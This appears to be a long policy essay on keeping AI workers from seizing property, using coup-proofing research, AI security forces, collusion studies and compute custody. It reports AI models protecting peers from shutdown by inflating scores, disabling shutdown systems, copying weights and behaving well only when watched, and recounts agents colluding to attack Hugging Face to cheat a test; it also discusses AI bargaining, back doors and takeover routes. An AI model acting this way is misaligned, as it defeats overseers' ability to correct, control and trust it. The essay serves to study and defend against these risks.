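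De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail to learn why splitting the forces worked. She found that it worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. Drawing on De Bruin's 2020 book, Emily VanMeter explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* that members of a second force resist because they expect the new rulers to see them as a threat and disband them.

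The kind of force may matter too. According to The Strategy Bridge, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here because a ruler who already fears a coup is more likely to create a new force. De Bruin acknowledges that her evidence can't rule out this explanation. Other researchers are more doubtful about the whole strategy. The economist Gutmann writes that his own research left him unimpressed by how well it prevents coups. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, mention an earlier study that found no reduction in coup attempts or successes. *The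 Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated methods give rulers more time but leave the general risk of a coup high.

Splitting an AI force could lead to more revolts but fewer successful ones, even without resentment. For example, this would happen if each force had a 20 percent chance of turning against humans, independently of the others, and one loyal force could defeat all the rest.

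| Number of forces | Chance that at least one turns | Chance that all turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |

If two security forces each have a 20 percent chance of turning against humans, independently of each other, the chance that both turn is 4 percent. This is below the 6 percent that workers on a subsistence wage need for a revolt to be worthwhile. But fighting between forces is more likely with two than with one, and it could destroy much of the property they were guarding. If the forces share a flaw that makes them turn together, the chance that they all turn stays at 20 percent however many there are.

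### Where AI forces differ from human ones

Members of a presidential guard fight plotters partly to save their own jobs and lives. An AI force that does not mind deletion has no such reason, and would resist plotters only if its training had made it loyal. Designers could give each force a stake in its own survival, but a force with strong interests might act against humans to pursue them.

De Bruin's findings also suggest that dividing human forces does little to stop plotters from coordinating. It would probably do even less among AI systems that can exchange messages instantly. Human plotters struggle to convince a rival unit that they will not disband it after the coup, but AI systems that could inspect one another's code might find such promises easier to believe.

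AI workers may not resent a new police force, but they could still have a reason to attack before it is ready. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of success today, and the new force will cut it to 3 percent next year. If an attack is worthwhile for them above a 6 percent chance, they would gain by attacking now. Humans could avoid this by building the force while the workers are still too weak to win. Dictators, by contrast, often wait. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that they split their forces more after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate. A failed seizure of power by AI workers might give humans a similar opportunity, but humans could not count on surviving one.

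Another difference is the number of trusted recruits. Quinlivan notes that the United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order by force during an internal conflict may take 20 per 1,000. Alawites, Asad's religious minority, were 12 percent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered only 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. A community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 men of that age, so a ruler who wants a large army must recruit from groups he trusts less.

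Anyone with one trusted saved state of an AI can copy it to create a security force of any size. This helps humans who are outnumbered by AI workers, but it helps a would-be dictator just as much.

De Bruin's record covers traditional military coups but not self-coups, so it provides little evidence about a lawful commander who misuses an obedient AI force. It also doesn't cover a workforce that starts outside the security services. It applies most closely to a rebellion by the enforcement AI itself.

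### Shulman's police and joint teams

In his 2010 paper, Shulman applies his method to police forces, whose officers would be copies of one tested saved state and would be regularly replaced with fresh copies. There could be billions of officers, perhaps one for every other resident. Shulman thought such a force could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian government. Resetting the officers keeps their loyalties from changing but doesn't ensure that the original loyalties are good.

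Resetting the officers also limits what they can learn. Workers who keep their memories could find a trick that fools one officer, and it would then fool every copy until humans changed the saved state. If officers made the same mistake in many places on the same day, that would suggest the workers had found such a trick. Long investigations would depend on written records, which somebody could alter between shifts.

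Shulman also proposed a design for states that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty. Each state would contribute copies of its own trusted mind to joint inspection teams. A team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. All members could check the sensor recordings, and each would have its own way to alert the outside world. Their messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide codes in them. Regular resets would stop inspectors from using what they learned to attack the country they had inspected.

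Humans could guard their property with teams of this kind, each with one member from each of several rival developers or countries. If each of three members has an independent 20 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that none would raise the alarm is only 0.8 percent. But the chance that at least one is disloyal is 49 percent, and a disloyal member could raise false alarms until humans stopped responding. Humans would also need a force strong enough to act on an alarm.

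The teams depend on their members distrusting one another. Full coordination is an assumption about AI workers, but if it extended to every AI system, including the inspectors, a team of AIs from three developers would be no safer than a team from one.

### Equipment and compute

The security force needs to be strong enough to stop the workers, but not so strong that it could rebel without help. Niger's presidential guard shows the danger of making a force too strong. According to ADF Magazine, Mahamadou Issoufou, president from 2011 to 2021, had the head of the guard turn it into a powerful and heavily armed unit because he believed it would protect him from coups. In 2023 the guard led a coup against his successor, Mohamed Bazoum.

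*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes a similar pattern elsewhere. Special-forces officers took power in Guinea in 2021. Members of a special-forces unit tried to do the same in Benin in December 2025, but loyal troops, Nigerian airstrikes and a regional intervention stopped them within hours. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes want governments to strengthen civilian oversight and the rest of the army, but they do not recommend abolishing elite units. For AI forces, Benin suggests that it helps to have allies whose forces the plotters don't control.

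Where a security force is stationed matters as well as how strong it is. De Bruin told Hamilton College that a counterweight to the army must report to the government separately from the army and have access to the centers of power that a coup would target. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader made success significantly more likely. The people who can replace an AI force would be obvious targets for the same reason. They could work in different places, protected by different forces, so that no single force could capture them all.

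The compute needed for policing depends on how closely the force watches the workers. At the conflict rate of 20 officers per 1,000, ten million workers would need 200,000 AI officers. If each officer used as much compute as a worker, the force would add 2 percent to the total. One officer per worker, the extreme case Shulman imagined, would double the total. These figures are rough guides, since human ratios may not suit workers that think quickly and plan together. The force would also have to grow with the workforce.

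The officers should run on machines that the workers do not administer, because otherwise the workers could pause them. Forethought also suggests geofencing, which would confine autonomous weapons to set areas, and a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command. That limit might have to be low because, as Forethought notes, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening. Repeated requests from the force for weapons or access it did not need for its work would be a reason to investigate.

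### Who may retrain or replace the force

A force that refuses an illegal order gives little protection if whoever gave the order can retrain the force and try again. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI security forces should therefore resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. But a disloyal force could call any correction illegal and resist it, so humans need a procedure for lawful changes that is easy to recognize and hard to fake.

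One option is to require several organizations to agree. Suppose a court, the two largest parties in the legislature, the defense ministry and an independent auditor each hold a digital key. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of coming under hostile control, independently of the others.

If any one of the five keys is enough to retrain the force, a hostile party has a 41 percent chance of being able to do so. If a change requires all five, it has the same chance of being able to block a needed repair. If any three are enough, it needs three keys to do either, and the chance of each falls to about 0.9 percent. That chance would be much higher if all five keyholders relied on advice from the same AI workers.

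Replacing part of the force on a regular schedule would give humans practice at replacing it and might reveal resistance early. A force that delayed a routine replacement, or hid copies of itself beforehand, would show that it was dangerous. But a patient force might cooperate every time until it was ready to rebel, so years of smooth replacements would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the force was loyal.

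### Buying from several developers

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several providers makes it less likely that a hidden flaw in one company's AI, or one executive's secret plan, affects the whole force. It also lets a government replace a supplier without disarming itself.

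Forces bought under separate contracts may not be independent, because two suppliers might adapt the same base model, buy the same training data or use the same AI workers to write their code. A buyer would have to ask about each of these and keep the forces under separate commanders.

Governments are already using general-purpose AI for military work. According to Forethought, US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in the conflict with Iran. The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. No regulation specifically covers the military's use of general-purpose AI. Contracts often forbid companies to keep data about how the government uses their models, which makes abuse hard for them to notice.

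A dispute between Anthropic and the department has drawn congressional attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Forethought sees a chance to act through the defense and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year. It proposes that agencies keep full logs of how they use AI, and that software report suspicious behavior to courts or congressional committees.

Safeguards of this kind reduce military strength. Quinlivan found that Iraq and Syria weakened their armies by diverting resources to protect their governments. Forethought acknowledges that some of its proposed rules could slow the adoption of AI, and favors those that weaken the military only slightly. A government that expects a war soon may be tempted to buy the single most capable system and put it under one commander.

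## Testing whether separately trained AIs would side with one another

Even a security force from another developer might side with the AI workers. Its developer's training methods might have given it the same flaws, or it might favor the workers because they are AIs too. It might also have no sympathy for them but agree to stand aside in return for a share of the property.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. Matching mistakes would suggest that the AIs share flaws, while special treatment of other AIs would suggest favoritism. The AIs could bargain only if they can trust each other to keep a secret deal.

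### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

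Buying a model from another company reduces agreement only a little. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement above chance remained between models that shared neither. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

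This could matter for enforcement because an AI that polices others has to recognize wrongdoing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It especially inflated the scores of models from its own company.

Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Correlations among human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions and found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model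 and 0.40 between models from different developers.

They also worked out how many independent forecasters a group of N models is worth if the correlation between each pair is ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2. Adding more models with that correlation cannot raise the total above 2.5.

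A similar calculation applies to security forces. If each of two forces has a probability p of turning against humans, and ρ is the correlation between their turning, the chance that both turn is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20 percent, the results are:

| Correlation between the forces | Chance that both turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.12 | 6% |
| 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.77 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

Workers on a subsistence wage need a chance of at least 6 percent. Two such forces would keep the chance below that only if the correlation were below about 0.12, which is near the bottom of the range for human forecasters.

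But none of these studies measures disloyalty. Models may share wrong answers because they learned from the same web pages, while their motives may depend more on later training, which differs between companies. Begin and colleagues found that one common kind of later training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, raised the correlation between runs of one model from 0.56 to 0.80. That makes copies of a model more alike, but it doesn't show that different companies' models develop the same motives. The correlations are a reason to doubt that two forces are independent, but they are a poor estimate of how often both would rebel.

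Experiments with AI traders are better evidence about whether the workers could fool several forces at once than about whether separately trained AIs would side with one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) put AI traders in a simulated market and gave them a reliable signal of an asset's value. With ordinary market commentary, every order from the three models tested moved the price in the right direction. The researchers then added eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 percent for a Gemini model and to 54 and 42 percent for two Claude models.

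In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, after adjusting for how each responded to the asset's true value. Having the same developer made no significant difference, but a test with only 21 pairs could easily miss a modest effect. Workers might therefore mislead every security force with the same false reports. To reduce this risk, humans could give each force its own sensors and sources of information.

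They could also give officers different jobs. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies of a model roles such as skeptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the answers less accurate. Assigning roles takes little effort, but it would not remove a flaw in the underlying model.

### Traits that pass through training data

A force can also pick up the workers' traits directly if its developer trains it on text that the workers wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in a paper on "subliminal learning" that this can happen even when the text looks harmless. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls. Hostile tendencies passed on in the same way.

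The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. This is probably because the numbers carry traces of the teacher's internal arrangement, which affect only a student that started with nearly the same arrangement. Training such a student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its other behavior toward the teacher's.

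Someone buying a security force therefore gains more protection from choosing a different base model than from choosing a different company. If a company adapted the workers' base model, it could transfer a hidden trait through data that passed every inspection. But a different base model does not protect against open persuasion. If the workers wrote training documents arguing that police should never disconnect an AI, any model trained on them could learn that view from what the text says.

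### Whether models favor other AIs

Enforcement AIs with none of the workers' flaws might still be too lenient with them. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between descriptions of products, research papers and films picked AI-written versions more often than human judges did. The writing style may explain these choices, so they are weak evidence of loyalty to AIs.

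*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how models treat other AIs, which is closer to the work of policing them. It put five models in seven simulated workplaces and measured how often each one comforted, helped or protected another AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 percent of the time, and the other four 27 to 32 percent of the time.

Claude and Gemini were kinder to models from their own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated outsiders. The researchers then changed the names Claude saw and found that a model's name had a clear effect on how Claude treated it, but its actual identity did not. In a resource-sharing task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but to another Claude labeled as GPT-5.5 only 15 percent of the time.

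If this carried over to police work, a force from a rival developer would be less likely to favor the workers than one from their own developer. But workers could exploit the bias by claiming to belong to the officers' family. Humans could replace names with random numbers in the officers' case files, although writing style might still identify the workers.

Claude showed the bias in five of the seven workplaces, but one of those results did not hold up when the researchers repeated the test. They don't know the cause, and they warn that apparent concern for other AIs might be ordinary helpfulness or a general dislike of anything resembling harm.

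### Models that protect other models from deletion

Enforcement AI would sometimes have to disconnect or delete workers. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) used scenarios set in a fictional AI company to test whether models would carry out tasks that led to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, a model scored another model's work, which the researchers had chosen because it deserved to fail, and knew that a low score meant the other model would be shut down. In another, the model had to clear files from a server that held the other model's weights.

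Each model learned from company records or a memory file how well it had worked with the other model, but nobody told it to protect that model. All eight models still sometimes did so by inflating the other model's score, disabling the shutdown system, copying the other model's weights elsewhere, or behaving well only when they thought humans were watching.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown system in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Every model also gave some protection to models it had worked badly with, though less than to trusted ones.

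Such results can depend heavily on how researchers word the task. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped trying to avoid their own shutdown when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team behind the new experiments, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. Her team does not know why the models behaved this way. The possible explanations it suggests are role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm or a real wish to preserve other models.

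A 2026 replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the eight models, with 50 trials per condition. It confirmed that models protected colleagues, and did so more when they had a good history with them, but it did not confirm the original rates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of those rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, perhaps because Google had updated the model. Both teams relied on a small AI model for some of the scoring.

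The replication then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. This is good evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, but it is only partly reassuring, because an enforcement AI that would spare anyone would still fail to stop AI workers.

Another experiment gave models a role close to that of enforcement AI. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report based on the German newspaper Bild, researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford asked AI agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases. One agent compared shutdown to murder if the other system would lose its memory or identity. Humans might therefore meet less resistance if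 they asked enforcement AI to pause workers and save their states. Researchers could test this by running the same trials with and without a guaranteed backup.

Training may also reduce collusion. *PROVE* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B in a simulated task where AI agents can collude. Its collusion rate fell to 1 percent, while ten models without this training had rates from 14 to 85 percent. The training took fewer than 200 interactions and did not make the model worse at its task. But the test used the same environment as the training, so the model might still collude in an unfamiliar one.

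Ordinary training may change how AIs protect one another without making them do it less. When *Peer preservation in LLMs* followed one small model through three stages of training, the total rate of protective behavior stayed about the same. By the end, the model copied weights less often, but it was more likely to behave well only when it thought humans were watching. A buyer who tested only for copying would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

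It's unclear whether stronger models would make better enforcers. The same replication found that protection generally fell as models in one family got larger, though not with every increase in size. In an exploratory analysis, *Colosseum* (2026) found that larger models took fewer collusive actions when two agents had a secret channel but no instruction to collude. But in *PROVE*'s comparison, the model that was best at the task, Claude Opus 4.6, colluded in 82 percent of episodes.

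### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a large scale outside any experiment designed to test cooperation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

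The agents assigned tasks to one another and developed rules for shared equipment. Some risked failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

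This supports Shulman's expectation that copies would make sacrifices for a group, with some qualifications. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they had little to lose and could all benefit from a way to cheat. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Workers close to eviction could reason the same way. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may also have thought of the group as one larger self, in which case they were not helping others. Their coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict.

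The incident provides little evidence about whether an enforcement force built by another developer would side with the AI workers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* identifies the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, both built by OpenAI. OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behavior behind the attack, and another company's training might not have. Anthropic and Meta said afterwards that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so a willingness to break rules is not unique to OpenAI's models. But the agents in the OpenAI incident did not have to win over a rival developer's models, or a model whose job was to stop them.

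A useful experiment would put AI workers from one developer and AI guards from another in a closed simulation, let the workers message the guards, and count how many guards joined them, reported their plan or did nothing. Repeating it with guards from the workers' own developer would help measure how separate training affects the guards' responses.

### Whether AIs could trust each other to keep a deal

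A force with no special sympathy for the workers might still help them if both would gain. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AIs could make such deals and leave humans out. The AIs might inspect one another's minds to check their honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier to check, or build a new AI that all of them trusted.

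In their view, humans could not join these agreements because we could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us. AIs that robbed humans would also not lose one another's trust, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer steals from people.

Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than humans but still expects private information and weak promises to hinder deals. Either side may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving away an advantage. Inspection may not solve either problem, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. Sharing the weights would not necessarily reveal what a model will do.

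Research on current models provides some support for Assadi's doubts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites research in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In one of the simulated workplaces that Cassel and colleagues built, a Gemini model tried to get computing time that a Kimi model was using by sending it a fake system message announcing that the simulation was over and telling it to cancel its jobs. Models usually recognized such tricks. Cassel and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which leading models tended to betray one another unless they had a mechanism such as contracts, which suggests that better mechanisms could make models more cooperative.

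The most ambitious mechanism is what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. The workers and the security force might agree on its goals, train it jointly and inspect the result. They would then give it control of something both needed, such as the seized data centers, so it could punish whichever side broke the deal.

Either side could corrupt the bot by hiding a back door in its code or training. The less capable side might be unable to find it, or to judge whether the design was fair. If the bot started from the workers' base model, the workers could also use subliminal learning, contributing harmless-looking data that made the bot favor them. A base model from a third developer would reduce that risk but would be harder to obtain in secret.

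Humans can also get in the way by controlling access to the officers' weights, which prevents the officers from redesigning themselves or showing their weights to the workers. Building a treaty bot also takes computing time that an auditor might notice. These obstacles are practical, though, and would disappear if the workers administered the force's computers. Yudkowsky and Soares are also describing AIs far more capable than today's, so distrust among current models is only weak evidence against their argument.

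A simpler deal might not need a treaty bot. The force would only have to respond late to an alarm, and the workers could deliver part of what they promised beforehand. The two sides could build trust through small favors first, such as the workers giving the force extra computing time in return for ignoring a minor theft. Humans should therefore investigate unexplained gifts to the force and alarms it failed to respond to.

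### Outbidding the workers

The workers could offer the force a share of human property, more compute, or freedom from deletion and retraining. In the earlier example, a successful seizure takes workers on a subsistence wage from 5 units to 85. Suppose the force's help gives them a 90 percent chance of success, and both lose everything if they fail. Together they could expect 0.9 × 85, or 76.5 units. The workers need only 5 of these to match what they would have in peace, which leaves up to 71.5 for the force.

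To match that with money alone, humans would have to give the force 71.5 of their 100 units. But if the force thought the workers had only a 20 percent chance of paying, the workers' offer would be worth just 14.3 units to it, and humans could beat it with 15. In this example, Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Assadi changes the price of loyalty by about 57 units.

The force might trust the workers whether or not they were honest, because it would still have its weapons after the seizure and could use them to take its share. The workers would then have to fear that it would take everything, much as coup plotters have to worry about the rival unit that helped them.

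Humans have one advantage in the bidding because courts can enforce their promises. They could pay the force through an independent trust, so no official could stop the payments. They could also promise to preserve the weights of retired officers, which is cheap and would remove one of the workers' best offers. Kahn notes that Anthropic already tells Claude it will try to preserve the weights of withdrawn models.

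Today's enforcement AIs will eventually be obsolete, so how obsolete AIs are treated matters to them. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argued that the fear of being robbed next also applies to weaker AIs, which may one day be as useless to other AIs as humans are. An older security force could reason the same way, especially if it had its own savings. Filan objected that the AIs might adopt a rule of robbing only those that no longer do useful work. Assadi replied that nobody who expects to become obsolete would want that rule.

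An officer with no lasting desires would be harder to bribe. Resetting an officer every day would also make it harder to bribe, because it could not enjoy the reward. Resetting would not have this effect on an officer that cares about what happens after its reset, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms do.

Humans could also offer fake bribes to catch officers who accept them. If nine of every ten bribes came from human testers, and any officer who accepted one lost its post, an offer that would be worth 71.5 units if real would have an expected value of only about 7. A reward for reporting bribes would reduce the temptation further. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stayed silent, which suggests that officers may not report bribes by default and that developers would have to train them to do so. The workers might still get around the traps by proving that their offer was real,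 for example by first taking over a data center that humans would never hand over for a test.

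## Finding out who really holds the data centers, chips and power

AI workers who had won over the enforcement AI would still need machines and electricity, and humans who control the compute can deny them both. To do that, humans need custody of the compute as well as ownership. Custody means physical and administrative power over a facility, such as being able to enter it, switch off its machines and decide who may use them. AI workers could take custody of a facility while its legal owner stayed the same.

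To check custody, humans can list what the workers need to keep running and work out who could take each thing away.

### Five things the workers need

According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), an advanced AI would need data centers, networks, robots, production and power to operate across the world, though some of these alone might let it survive in one region.

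For data centers, chips and power, an inspector should ask who owns them, who has custody of them, which tasks AI already does, and how long they would keep running if people withdrew. Nobody seems to have published an answer to the last question, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

| Need | Usual owner | Who has custody day to day | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|---|---|
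| Data centers | Cloud companies and a few AI developers | Site technicians, and whoever administers the control software | Days to months, until cooling or electrical equipment fails |
| Networks | Telecommunications and cloud companies | Network engineers, who mostly work remotely | Weeks to months, losing links as cables and routers fail |
| Robots | Factories, warehouses and robot makers | Whoever can update the robots' software | Days to weeks without repairs |
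| Production | Chipmakers, mines and equipment makers | Plant engineers and operators | Advanced chipmaking would stop almost at once |
| Power | Utilities, or the data center's owner | Control-room staff and fuel suppliers | Hours to weeks, depending on the fuel |

The workers would last only until the first essential thing failed, probably power. Chips would last much longer. If a tenth of the working chips broke each year without being replaced, about half would still work after six and a half years. Workers who could keep the power and cooling going might therefore have several years to learn to make chips.

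It is hard to tell how much of this infrastructure AI already runs. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of US critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, and that AI agents manage complex tasks in nearly every sector of that infrastructure. But an agent that opens valves has far more control than one that drafts maintenance reports. An inspector would have to ask at each site what would stop working if someone disconnected the AI.

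### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The largest sites can use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 at Stargate Abilene in Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch often infers these figures from visible cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

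Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so governments could influence how it is used through just five boards of directors. But AI workers who took over those companies' administrative systems would gain control of the same compute.

The company that uses AI chips often doesn't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle data center and Oracle as the owner of Abilene. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no operational control over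 those machines.

Several organizations may be able to stop the same AI worker. The developer can revoke its accounts, the cloud company can cut off the developer, and a technician can disconnect the server. This gives humans some protection if each organization can act without the others, but much less if AI workers administer all their systems.

### Why a few small sites could be enough

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and it has to do this for trillions of tokens.

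Take a model with 200 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The total training compute is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training the model in three months takes about 6,000 chips. Running a thousand copies of the finished model, each generating 50 tokens per second, takes only 40 chips.

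Those 40 chips fit in five servers, which together draw about 50 kilowatts, as much as 40 average American homes. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts when complete, 2,000 times as much, and says smaller sites are harder to find. In September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably don't use most AI compute, so inspecting their sites would miss much of it.

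The large sites still matter because a whole workforce needs a lot of compute. At the same rates, ten million copies would need 400,000 chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to run models for customers and half for research and training. If humans held every large site, they could probably reduce a workforce of millions to thousands. But a few thousand workers could hide, plan and try to recover the rest.

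Humans therefore need to keep track of the weights as well as the chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights in this example take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. An inspector should ask who can copy them, where every copy is, and whether the AI workers keep the records.

### Sites that make their own power

A utility can remotely cut off power to a data center that relies on the public grid, but not to one that generates its own electricity.

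In July 2026, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, planned to build on-site power, according to the research firm Cleanview. Another firm, Occam Edge, was tracking 12 projects with on-site generation as their main supply and about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. If the two counts are comparable, the 12 projects make up about 12 percent of the capacity with plans for on-site power, and a smaller share of all planned capacity.

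Much of this off-grid power may never be built. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios he expected many of the plans to fail, and Colossus 1, which started off the grid, has since connected to it. But the largest new proposals still include fully off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026).

A site with its own generators may still depend on fuel from outside. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle. If a pipeline does supply a site, whoever controls the valves can stop the gas. Humans could not cut off a site's fuel this way if it ran on solar panels with batteries, or on a nuclear reactor with years of fuel inside it.

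On-site power also needs people to maintain it. Gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site had to use diesel generators. The Abilene data center reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment. These failures happened with human staff present, so an unattended site would probably do worse.

Gruetzemacher proposes that every large power source keep a physical shutdown control that humans operate and no cyberattack can bypass. Two people would have to prove their identities in person to restart the power source. The owner of a private power plant could add such a control too, ideally in a building that the data center's own systems can't lock.

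### The people who keep the machines running

If AI workers can't repair, build and replace their own machines, humans could eventually stop them by refusing to do that work. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR describes the opposite case, a "self-sufficient" AI that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died.

Self-sufficient AIs would have to keep repairing their existing power plants, buildings and chips just to stay running. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers, and build new data centers and power plants. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, though she says she doesn't know the number.

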